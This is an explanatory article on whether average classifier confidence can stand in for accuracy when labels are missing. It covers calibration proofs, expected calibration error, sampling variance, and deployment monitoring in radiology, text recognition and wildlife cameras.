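# Average Confidence as a Stand-in for Accuracy in Image Classifiers

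## What is average confidence, and why is it used in place of accuracy?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might classify a photograph of a skin lesion as "benign" or "malignant". It also outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users tend to read as the chance that the class is right. Average confidence is the mean of those numbers over a set of images. Accuracy is the share of the same images whose predicted class matches the true label. Calculating accuracy requires the true labels, while average confidence requires only the classifier's output. Operators who have no labels therefore often use average confidence to estimate accuracy, taking an average of 0.90 as an estimate that the classifier is right on nine images in ten.

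Using average confidence in place of accuracy makes sense if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that at every confidence level, the share of predictions that are correct equals the confidence. A calibrated classifier's average confidence matches its accuracy, apart from chance variation in the sample. But the way a classifier computes its confidence does not guarantee calibration.

### From logits to an average

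The final layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the K logits of an image into K positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives an image logits of 2, 1 and 0 for fox, badger and cat. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts "fox", the class with the largest value, and its confidence is that value, 0.665.

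Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction as "fox" and the classes in the same order, but raises the confidence to 0.867. The overall scale of the logits doesn't affect which class is predicted, so it doesn't affect accuracy, but it strongly affects confidence. Two networks could therefore make identical predictions on every image and still differ widely in average confidence.

If a classifier's confidences on five images are 0.665, 0.95, 0.88, 0.99 and 0.715, its average confidence is 0.84. If four of the five predictions are correct, accuracy is 0.80, and the signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, is +0.04. The classifier is overconfident on average when the gap is positive and underconfident when it is negative. The gap would be the same whichever of the five predictions was wrong, even the one at 0.99.

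Average confidence also cannot fall below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, because each image's confidence is the largest of K probabilities that sum to 1. With two classes, average confidence is at least 0.5 even when every prediction is wrong and accuracy is zero.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe the same steps for medical images. They compute the mean of the largest softmax values on labelled images from development, expect it to reflect accuracy there, and then apply the procedure to unlabelled images from a new site. They add that raw softmax values from modern networks are a poor guide and must be adjusted first.

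### Why the labels are missing

Some systems get their labels automatically. *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that forecasts tomorrow's share prices, which can be checked a day later. The paper contrasts this with the many applications in which the true answer arrives after a long delay or not at all.

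In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023) ruled out ordinary quality-control charts for their mammography software because the diagnosis comes too long after the prediction to be used to check it.

In other cases, the obstacle is the expense of having people label the images. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, give the example of licence-plate recognition, where labelling test images is very expensive and even labelling every car would miss much of the variety in lighting and weather. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, observe that most evaluations of deployed radiology tools cover only small subsets of the cases because a radiologist has to do the labelling.

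Some systems never receive labels. By 2018, the National Library of the Netherlands had put more than 12 million newspaper pages online, with text that software had extracted from the page images. Its research group, KB Lab (2018), admitted that "we have never really known what the quality is" of that text. Automation can also remove existing sources of labels. Hospitals audit chest X-ray reports by looking for discrepancies between readers, and *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that such audits are no longer available once software reports the normal X-rays without a human reader.

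### How images in use differ from images in development

Developers nearly always have some labelled images, called the source data, and know the classifier's accuracy on them. The classifier is then used on unlabelled images, called the target data. Its accuracy may be different there if the target data differ from the source data, a difference called distribution shift. P(x) is how often each kind of image x occurs, P(y) is how often each label y occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely label y is for a given image x.

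Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a wildlife classifier might be moved to a new forest, where the vegetation and light are different but a fox is still labelled a fox. Such a shift can reduce accuracy substantially. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens et al., 2026) describes an earlier model, developed on camera-trap images from the United States, whose accuracy fell to 81.8% on Canadian images of the same species.

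Label shift means that P(y) changes while the images within each class look the same. For example, during an epidemic a larger share of chest X-rays show pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on film. P(y|x) usually changes too, because an ambiguous shadow is more likely to be pneumonia when pneumonia is common.

In concept shift, the correct label for a given image changes. For example, pathologists might revise their grading criteria so that a slide which counted as benign last year counts as suspicious now. If the images stay the same and only the correct labels change, the logits and average confidence stay the same while accuracy drops. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions about the new data, unlabelled inputs and model outputs do not determine true performance.

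### Four uses of the same scores

People put confidence scores to at least four uses, and a classifier's scores can be good for one of them and useless for another.

Estimating the level of accuracy is the most demanding task because the estimate has to match the share of images the classifier actually got right, for example this month. An average confidence of 0.90 is wrong if the true accuracy is 0.80, even if the scores are informative in other ways. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that researchers mostly test such estimates on sets of thousands of images, while an operator monitoring a system often has only hundreds at a time. Accuracy is also not always the figure that matters. Li and colleagues note that it can approach 100% on unbalanced data if a classifier puts every image in the majority class. In cancer screening, such a classifier would miss every cancer.

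Tracking change over time requires only that the scores change when accuracy changes. Aguilar and colleagues took this approach with 36,581 records from four American radiology centres, collected between April 2021 and December 2022. Their software gives each mammogram a suspicion score from 1 to 10. For each centre, they compared the histogram of scores with a reference histogram from an evaluation before deployment. Over the whole period, the correlations were between 0.975 and 0.998. When they deliberately compared one centre's scores with the reference for another manufacturer's machines, the correlation fell to 0.374. They proposed an alert for correlations below 0.95. This rule would have flagged one centre in a month when its correlation was only 0.923, but without diagnoses nobody can tell whether accuracy had changed. The method detects unusual scores but does not estimate how many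 readings were right.

Comparing models is common in text recognition, where a library may have several models for one old typeface. *Automatic quality evaluation and (semi-) automatic improvement of OCR models* (2016) lists model selection as one use for estimating quality without transcriptions. *Evaluation of HTR models without Ground Truth Material* (2022) describes a project that ranked its models by confidence during training and chose the top one. This works if the models are all overconfident to about the same degree. Otherwise, a less accurate model can rank higher. For example, a model with 85% accuracy and average confidence 0.95 would rank above one with 90% accuracy and average confidence 0.90.

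The remaining use of confidence is to decide which individual images to send to a person. This use depends only on the order of the scores (the ranking ability of confidence), so wrong predictions should mostly have lower confidence than correct ones. *MedJev* (2026) reports that a model for several kinds of medical image was 62.33% accurate over all test cases and 92.67% accurate on the 14.4% of cases where it was most confident. A clinic could get the higher accuracy from the model by referring all other cases to a clinician, but people would then have to read more than five cases in six.

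In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether the largest softmax value could separate correct from incorrect predictions, and whether it could detect images of a kind the network had never been trained to classify. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On three standard collections of small images, AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.93 for photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 0.87 for photographs in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100).

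These rankings are good, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the level of confidence is right. Squaring every confidence score would lower the average but keep the order, and therefore the AUROC, the same. In the same experiments, mean confidence on the images that the networks got wrong was still 86%, 80% and 66% respectively. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the softmax value is misleading as a measure of confidence when "viewed in isolation", but useful when compared with the values for other images.

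Average confidence nonetheless became the standard baseline for estimating accuracy. Researchers who proposed new estimators in the early 2020s compared them with it, but Kivimäki and colleagues complain that none of those papers explained the choice in detail or examined the theory behind it. They call average confidence a naive baseline and trace it to Hendrycks and Gimpel, so the usual citation for the practice is to a paper on a different problem. In late 2026, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* described average confidence as one of the most fundamental and widely used approaches.

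### What operators do

Much evidence shows that researchers use average confidence, but there are far fewer first-hand accounts of its use in deployed image systems. The most detailed accounts come from text recognition, a task related to image classification.

The most explicit documentation for a monitoring product is *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)* from NannyML, a software company with two staff members who co-wrote the study by Kivimäki and colleagues. For a two-class classifier, the method splits each predicted probability into an expected success and an expected error, so a "positive" prediction at 0.9 counts as 0.9 of a true positive and 0.1 of a false positive. Summing these fractions over all predictions gives estimates of accuracy, precision, recall and other measures. With more than two classes, the accuracy estimate is the mean probability of the predicted classes,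 which is average confidence. Before averaging, the software uses labelled reference data to check whether recalibrating the probabilities would reduce their expected calibration error, a standard measure of miscalibration, and recalibrates if so.

NannyML describes the estimate as unbiased if its assumptions hold. These assumptions are demanding: well-calibrated probabilities, no concept shift, a large enough sample, and no target data from regions that the model never saw in training. The tool is mainly for tabular data, although the calculation would run unchanged on an image classifier's output. The documentation illustrates the assumption about unseen regions with a model that is trained on young patients and then applied to middle-aged ones. An operator can spot that problem by looking at the age column. Images have no such column, so it is much harder to decide whether photographs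 from a new camera count as an unseen region.

In radiology, where image software is most widely in clinical use, the documentation mostly describes methods other than average confidence, or no monitoring at all. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mainly because their projects were still in early validation. Among the rest, and in the trial phases that others described, the most common method was to review past cases by hand and compare the software's result with the radiologist's report. Statistical methods were rare, though four interviewees thought that methods without true labels could be a supplement. The sample is small and the researchers recruited people with a known interest in AI, so ordinary departments may well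 do less. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the radiology department at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 of its own algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team tracks how often each one runs, technical failures, changes in scanner settings and patient demographics, and whether radiologists accept, rework or reject the results. These checks caught two algorithms whose weekly runs had dropped to zero because images no longer reached them, which an average of confidence scores could not have revealed. Most of the 17 algorithms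 outline organs or process images rather than classify them, so average confidence would be a less natural measure for them. Cook and colleagues say that few if any articles report practical experience of this kind.

A hospital might be unable to compute average confidence. Fang and colleagues describe all FDA-cleared radiology models in clinical use as black boxes, meaning that the buyer sees the result but not the intermediate outputs that softmax-based methods need.

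Libraries use confidence scores to judge the quality of digitized text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns page images into text and attaches a confidence to each character or word. In *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?*, Bubula, Baierer and colleagues used mean word confidence as an indicator of quality for almost 5 million pages at the Berlin State Library, after testing it on small sets of pages with correct transcriptions. With Tesseract, a widely used open-source engine, the correlation between word confidence and word error rate was between −0.84 and −0.95 on three such sets. With another engine, Eynollah, it was −0.81 on one set and only −0.50 on another.

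Even a strong correlation with accuracy does not make average confidence an estimate of accuracy. Mean word confidence over the whole Berlin collection was 0.785, which at face value means that about 21% of words are wrong. The straight line that Bubula and colleagues fitted for the Tesseract model they used on the collection gives an error rate of about 27% at that confidence. Their lines for a different Tesseract model, on other pages, give about 8%. (Word error rate also counts words that the engine inserted, so it is not exactly one minus accuracy, but that cannot account for a difference of this size.) Bubula and colleagues caution that the two models' scores are not directly comparable. KB Lab (2023), which studied 2,000 historical Dutch newspapers, similarly concluded that the reliability of the scores depends largely on how the engine is configured, and that any conversion from confidence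 to quality has to be worked out again for each set-up.

Other projects use average confidence to decide which pages to keep. *Supporting Land Reuse of Former Open Pit Mining Sites using Text Classification* (2021) describes a collection of German documents so varied that transcribing a test set was impractical. The researchers averaged Tesseract's word confidence over each page and kept pages above 75%. They gave a score of 0 to any page on which the engine found no text. In a set of 290,000 digitised newspaper pages that *OCR and its problems* examines, the software instead gave blank pages the highest score, 100. Blank pages can therefore lower or raise a collection's average, depending on how they are scored. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) reports mean confidence by category for classifiers that sort newspaper clippings. Its text classifier has a mean of exactly 1.000 for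 "Empty" because a fixed rule assigns that label without making a prediction.

Fergus and colleagues released a model that finds and names British mammals and birds in camera-trap images, and reported average confidence in place of accuracy for its final test set. Across the 4,820 images in that set, mean confidence per species ranged from 0.959 to 0.988. They left precision and recall against hand-checked labels for later work, and acknowledged that "a detector can be confidently wrong". They did report precision and recall on a separate validation set, where 98.8% of detections were correct and the model found 96.5% of the animals. Both sets came from the same pool of sites and cameras as the training images, so neither result measures performance at a new site. The averages also leave out the eight test images in which the model detected nothing, because a missed animal has no confidence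 score.

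## When does average confidence equal accuracy?

Average confidence equals accuracy, apart from chance variation, if the classifier is calibrated on the images it is being used on. A short proof of this also shows why the two can be equal when a classifier is not calibrated, and why they can differ when a classifier that was calibrated in development is used on new images.

### Calibration and the proof

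Let S be the confidence of a randomly chosen prediction, and let C be 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Kivimäki and colleagues define a classifier as perfectly calibrated within a given distribution of images and labels if

$$P(C = 1 \mid S = s) = s \quad \text{for every confidence } s$$

At s = 0.8, for example, 80% of the predictions are correct. Accuracy is P(C = 1).

To get from the definition to accuracy, write p(s) for how often confidence s occurs in the target data. Multiply both sides of the definition by p(s), and then add up over all values of s:

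$$\int_0^1 s\,p(s)\,ds = \int_0^1 P(C=1 \mid S=s)\,p(s)\,ds$$

The left side sums the confidences, each weighted by its frequency, so it is the expected confidence, E[S]. The right side sums the share correct at each confidence level, weighted by that level's frequency, so it is the accuracy, P(C = 1). Expected confidence therefore equals accuracy.

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 200 images a confidence of 0.60, 300 images 0.80 and 500 images 0.96. It should get about 120, 240 and 480 of them right, or 840 out of 1,000, for an accuracy of about 0.84. Its average confidence is (120 + 240 + 480)/1,000, which is also 0.84.

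A classifier does not have to be good for its average confidence to equal its accuracy. If 70% of skin lesions are benign, a program that gives the answer "benign" with confidence 0.70 whatever the photograph shows is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the general case, in which a model that always predicts the average is calibrated but can be very inaccurate.

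Both p(s) and P(C = 1 | S = s) in the proof refer to the target data, so calibration on the source data is not enough. For example, a wildlife classifier might give confidence 0.8 to a large group of photographs, half taken by day and half at night. If it is right on 90% of the daytime photographs and 70% of the night ones, it is right on 80% of the group and is calibrated. If the camera then moves to a site where 90% of such photographs are taken at night, which is a pure covariate shift, accuracy falls to 72% while average confidence stays at 0.8.

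Only a stronger form of calibration would rule this out. In *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration. The definition above corresponds to the third, "moderate" calibration. The fourth, "strong" calibration, requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. An image classifier with this property would give the true probability for day and night photographs separately, and its average confidence would still equal its accuracy under any covariate shift. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration a utopian goal.

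### A zero gap without calibration

Calibration is sufficient for the equality but not necessary. The expected signed gap is the average, over all predictions, of the difference between confidence and the share correct at that confidence:

$$E[S] - P(C=1) = E\big[\,S - P(C=1 \mid S)\,\big]$$

The gap is zero if overconfidence at some levels offsets underconfidence at others. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 images, the classifier is right on 150 of the 200 images at 0.60, 240 of the 300 at 0.80 and 450 of the 500 at 0.96. It is underconfident by 15 points on the first group and overconfident by 6 points on the last. It still gets 840 right, so its accuracy equals its average confidence of 0.84.

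This kind of agreement depends on the mix of images. If the next 1,000 images include 100 with confidence 0.60, 200 with 0.80 and 700 with 0.96, and the share correct at each level stays the same, average confidence is 0.892 and accuracy is 0.865. A calibrated classifier would have no gap after the same change. Li and colleagues describe a common source of such offsetting errors. Classifiers trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones, so a correction that makes average confidence match accuracy overall can leave both errors in place.

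Statisticians call agreement of averages "mean calibration" or "calibration-in-the-large", and it is the weakest of the four levels of calibration that Van Calster and colleagues list. The term usually refers to the predicted risk of an event such as a disease. For average confidence, the event is "this prediction is correct", and a model can be calibrated in the mean for the disease but not for this event. Suppose a model gives half its patients a 90% risk and half a 10% risk, when the true rates are 70% and 30%. Its average predicted risk is 50%, which matches the true rate of disease. But its confidence in the likelier outcome is 90% for every patient, and it is right only 70% of the time.

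Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, aimed for the weaker condition. They divided all of a network's logits by one number, chosen so that average confidence equalled accuracy on labelled validation images, and called the result "calibrated on average". They tried this on eight image classifiers. Expected calibration error, which averages the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, fell for all eight but remained between 1.3% and 4.8%.

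### Why training rewards honest probabilities

Training gives some reason to hope that a network will be roughly calibrated. Most image classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, which for each image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true class. This loss is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

Suppose that among images that look a certain way, 70% are foxes and 30% are badgers. If the network outputs p for "fox", its expected loss is

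$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log (1-p)$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.611 at p = 0.7, 0.765 at p = 0.9 and 1.389 at p = 0.99. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is at exactly p = 0.7, the true share. A loss that only counted mistakes would not push the output toward 0.7, since the network would predict "fox" and be wrong 30% of the time whether it output 0.51 or 0.99.

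A loss is a strictly proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology, where in 1950 Glenn Brier looked for a scoring method that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. His rule used squared error. The logarithmic score, or cross-entropy loss, followed in 1952.

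The argument only covers a model that can output any probability for any image. Błasiok and colleagues give a simple example of a restricted model that reaches the lowest loss it can but is still severely miscalibrated. Negative cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and positive cases evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally common, so the true probability is 0.5 throughout. Logistic regression can only output a smooth S-shaped curve, which passes through 0.5 at a single point.

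Błasiok and colleagues show that a two-class model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its output probabilities would reduce its expected loss. If predictions at 0.9 are right only 80% of the time, for example, changing every 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the expected loss on those cases from 0.545 to 0.500. They think that well-trained deep networks come close to meeting this condition, because a few extra layers could carry out the adjustment. But the condition concerns loss on new data, while training reduces loss on the training images, and a network that has nearly memorised those images can be far too confident on others. Low loss on source data also does not establish that the condition holds on target data from another distribution.

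### How much difference chance makes

Even with perfect calibration, accuracy on one batch of images will rarely equal average confidence exactly, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. Kivimäki and colleagues treat each prediction as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability equal to the confidence. If the tosses are independent, the number of correct predictions follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is a binomial distribution generalised to coins with different biases. For confidences s₁ to sₙ,

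$$\text{mean} = \sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_i s_i(1-s_i)$$

For 500 images that all have confidence 0.9, the expected number correct is 450 and the variance is 500 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 45. The standard deviation is therefore 6.7 images, or 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. About 95% of such batches have an accuracy between 87.4% and 92.6%, which is within 1.96 standard deviations, or 2.6 points, of the mean. With 100 images the margin would be 5.9 points, and with 5,000 it would be 0.8 points.

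The margin also depends on how the scores are spread. If 400 of the 500 images have confidence 1.0 and 100 have confidence 0.5, the average is still 0.9, but only the predictions for those 100 images could be either right or wrong, so the standard deviation drops to 1.0 point. A binomial calculation from the average alone would overstate it. When nearly all scores are close to 1, the distribution is lopsided and the 1.96 rule becomes unreliable, but software can calculate the exact distribution almost instantly.

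The range of 87.4% to 92.6% accounts only for chance. If the classifier is right on only 80% of the images to which it gives 0.9, the range will almost never contain the true figure. More images make this worse in one respect, because the range narrows around the wrong value. With 50,000 images and the same 80% accuracy, it would be 89.7% to 90.3%.

The range is also too narrow if the predictions are not independent. Camera traps usually take a burst of images each time something moves. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) describes bursts of three to more than ten images, taken within seconds, with the same animal against nearly the same background. A classifier that mistakes a badger for a fox in one image will probably make the same mistake in the next. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number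 of images per burst and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two images in the same burst. If the 500 images are 50 bursts of ten and ρ is 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large, and the margin grows from 2.6 points to 6.2.

Effects of this size occur in practice. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) evaluates models that predict how videos continue, using 27,000 trials, many of them from the same videos. Accounting for the shared videos widened the confidence intervals by up to 2.12 times, as much as if there had been fewer than a quarter as many trials. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) compared two wildlife classifiers on 20,212 camera-trap images and found accuracies of 91.4% and 88.8%. If the images had been independent, the standard error of that difference would have been about 0.3 points, and the difference would have been clearly significant. When he resampled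 whole contributors, each of whom had supplied many images, the difference was not statistically significant.

Another difficulty arises when many images come from only a few sources. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated text classifiers with several texts per person. She found that the usual formula-based intervals needed two corrections to be accurate, one for the smaller effective number of texts and one for the appropriate degrees of freedom.

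### Tests with known answers

Kivimäki and colleagues released their study as a preprint in July 2024 and published the final version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2025. They prove the equality above and use it to show that, under perfect calibration, average confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimator of accuracy. Unbiased means that its errors average out to zero over many samples, and consistent means that it approaches the true accuracy as the sample grows. With n independent images, its variance is at most 1/(4n), so with 500 images its standard deviation cannot exceed 2.2 percentage points.

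The first test of the theory used simulated scores that were calibrated by construction. Each confidence came from a mixture of three distributions, with most of the mixture close to 1, and a random draw marked the prediction "correct" with probability equal to its confidence. Accuracy was 89.7%. A second version with fewer high scores had an accuracy of 83.8%. The simulation moved from the first version to the second in steps of 5%, with 1,000 trials at each step, in batches of 100 and of 500 predictions. Average confidence had a mean error close to zero at every step. Assuming that accuracy had not changed led to growing overestimates, while a rival estimator that counts the predictions above a confidence threshold gave growing underestimates.

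In a further 10,000 trials for each of five batch sizes, the 95% range from the Poisson binomial distribution contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The method that NannyML's monitoring software used at the time gave ranges that were much too wide, because it used only the new data's batch size, not its scores. These trials confirm that the calculations are right, but they cannot show whether any real classifier is calibrated, since the simulation assumes calibration.

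The second experiment used trained classifiers, none of them neural networks. Each data point had two numerical features and one of two labels, and the probability of each label depended only on the features. Points were easy to classify in some regions of the plane and hard in others. Kivimäki and colleagues trained seven standard models on 100,000 points, 20% of them hard, and used another 25,000 labelled points to recalibrate the models' scores. They then raised the share of hard points in the test data to 40%, 50% and 60%, which is again a pure covariate shift. For each share, they estimated accuracy on 1,000 batches of 500 points.

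In one version of the task, the best boundary between the classes was a straight line. With recalibrated scores, the mean absolute error of average confidence was 1.0 point for all seven models before the shift. That is about as low as it could be, because chance alone produces an average error of about 1 point in batches of this size. At the largest shift, the error was between 1.1 and 1.5 points for five models, but it rose to 2.6 for k-nearest neighbours and 2.9 for the random forest. The random forest's accuracy had fallen by only 3.8 points, so an error of 2.9 would have hidden much of the change. Averaged over all models and shifts, the error was 2.4 points with raw scores and 1.3 with recalibrated ones.

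In the other version, one class was concentrated in a ring, and the results were much more uneven.

| Model | Accuracy, no shift → largest shift | Error with raw scores (points) | Error with recalibrated scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.1% → 51.8% | 1.4 → 28.2 | 1.4 → 26.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 80.1% → 51.8% | 2.1 → 27.2 | 1.2 → 15.4 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 91.3% → 85.5% | 2.4 → 4.0 | 0.9 → 1.4 |
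| Support vector machine | 92.0% → 86.3% | 0.9 → 1.2 | 0.9 → 1.4 |
| Random forest | 90.6% → 84.4% | 3.2 → 5.7 | 0.9 → 1.5 |
| XGBoost | 92.0% → 87.0% | 0.9 → 1.0 | 0.9 → 1.0 |
| LightGBM | 92.2% → 86.9% | 0.9 → 1.1 | 0.9 → 1.1 |

Logistic regression and naive Bayes were too simple to mark off a ring. At every level of shift, their accuracy equals the share of negative points in the test data, as it would if they labelled every point negative. Recalibration had made their scores right for data in which 80% of points were negative. When that share, and therefore their accuracy, fell to 52%, the average confidence of logistic regression was still about 79%. The other five models had learned roughly the right probability for each part of the plane, so changing how often each part occurred had little effect on how closely their average confidence matched their accuracy.

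Across the seven models and four levels of shift, calibration error and estimation error were closely related. With recalibrated scores, the correlation was 0.980 for the straight boundary and 0.991 for the ring, though the second figure is high in large part because of the extreme errors of the two failed models. Some relationship is guaranteed, because the signed gap can never be larger than the expected calibration error on the same predictions. With raw scores, the correlations were lower, at 0.580 and 0.918, since errors in opposite directions can offset each other. For example, before the shift in the ring task, naive Bayes had a calibration error of 21.4%, but its average confidence differed from its accuracy by only 2.1 points.

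Kivimäki and colleagues compared average confidence with two other estimators, the threshold method and one that subtracts the change in average confidence from the known source accuracy. No method was best in every case, but with recalibrated scores, average confidence had the lowest mean error in both tasks, at 1.3 and 4.2 points, compared with 1.6 and 4.3 for the subtraction method. They conclude that estimating accuracy without labels reduces to keeping a model calibrated, and they ask future studies to report calibration errors, which earlier comparisons had left out.

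### From simulated points to images

With simulated data, unlike photographs, the experimenters know the true probability of every label, so they can be sure that only P(x) has changed and can attribute a failure to the model's scores. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about the mechanism: average confidence follows accuracy down when the model stays calibrated after the shift, but not otherwise.

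The simulation gives little evidence about how often models stay calibrated in real use. The same group later used real tabular data in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025). They trained an XGBoost model on each of eight datasets and averaged the results over 1,000 batches of 500 cases. On new cases from the source distribution, the estimated accuracy was within 0.41 percentage points of the truth for every dataset. On shifted data, the error was below 2 points for five of the eight datasets, but 3.6 for one on diabetes and 6.2 for one on hypertension. For ASSISTments, which records pupils' answers in an online tutoring system, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6% and the estimate was 31.6 points too high. XGBoost had been among the most reliable models in the simulation. The kind of shift in these datasets is unknown,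 so the correct answers for given inputs may have changed as well as the inputs themselves.

Image data differ even more from the simulation. The simulation had 100,000 training points on a plane, so almost any later point would be close to a training example, and the simulated shift only changed the proportions of familiar kinds of point. A photograph consists of thousands of pixel values, so images in use are much more likely to fall in regions that the training data didn't cover. Kivimäki and colleagues acknowledge that XGBoost and LightGBM may have done well because the data were simple. They also had only two classes and 25,000 labelled points for recalibration, far more than many image projects can set aside. For image classifiers with many classes, they cite experiments by Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in which most models' confidence scores became less reliable under covariate shift.

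## What does average confidence reveal about calibration error, and what does it hide?

Average confidence alone can't measure calibration, because calibration compares confidence with the share of predictions that are correct, and finding that share requires labels. An average of 0.84 could come from a perfectly calibrated classifier or from one that is right on half of its images. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out that measuring calibration requires a whole set of predictions with known accuracy.

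Once labels exist, the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy can be computed, and it equals the expected calibration error (ECE) with all predictions in a single group. Splitting the predictions into finer groups can only raise the ECE or leave it unchanged. A large gap therefore proves that a classifier is miscalibrated on those images, but a classifier with a small gap may be miscalibrated too.

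### Why the gap cannot exceed ECE

To compute ECE, researchers sort the labelled predictions into M groups, or bins, by confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 15 bins of equal width, and later papers often do the same. If bin m holds n_m of the n images, acc_m is the share of them that the classifier gets right, and conf_m is their average confidence, then

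$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\big|$$

With M = 1, the only bin holds every image, and the formula reduces to the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy.

With more bins, the signed gap is still the weighted sum of the gaps in the bins. The triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, then gives

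$$|\text{signed gap}| = \Big|\sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)\Big| \le \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\big| = \text{ECE}$$

The two sides are equal when no bin is overconfident or when no bin is underconfident, because then no bin's error offsets another's. The same reasoning applies to merging any two bins. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) makes the general point that coarser grouping can lower the estimate but never raise it.

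If a classifier has an ECE of 3% on a set of labelled images, its average confidence on those images is within 3 percentage points of its accuracy. This limit doesn't carry over to other images, because each acc_m can change under distribution shift, and recomputing it requires labels. In the ring simulation described above, for example, the average confidence of recalibrated logistic regression was close to its accuracy before the shift and far from it afterwards.

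### Errors that cancel and scores that carry no information

Suppose a classifier gives 500 images a confidence of 0.95 and another 500 a confidence of 0.55, and is right on 75% of each group. Its average confidence is 0.75, its accuracy is 0.75, and the signed gap is zero. But it is overconfident by 20 points on half the images and underconfident by 20 points on the other half, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times |0.95 - 0.75| + 0.5 \times |0.55 - 0.75| = 0.20$$

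A clinic that accepted the predictions at 0.95 and sent the rest to a specialist would expect 25 errors among the 500 it accepted, but would get 125. Using confidence to choose which cases to refer would not help either, because errors are just as common at 0.95 as at 0.55. The scores have an AUROC of 0.5, which means they are no better than chance at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones.

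A classifier can also have an ECE of zero but no ranking ability, like the program described earlier that always answers "benign". If a classifier reports 0.75 on every image and is right on 75% of them, its correct and wrong predictions all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is again 0.5.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) deliberately produced this case with a real network in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They tested a popular vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed its accuracy on 10,000 labelled images and assigned that number as the confidence of every prediction on 40,000 others. This reduced ECE from 9.42% to 0.18%, while temperature scaling, a standard correction, reduced it only to 2.59%. Accuracy stayed at 85.14%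 because the predicted classes had not changed. With a constant score, all images fall into one bin, so the 0.18% is the difference in accuracy between the two samples.

Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and ECE, or close variants of ECE, and note that readers could not detect this trick from those metrics. They don't dispute the papers' findings, but they want future work to include a measure that gets worse when every prediction has the same confidence.

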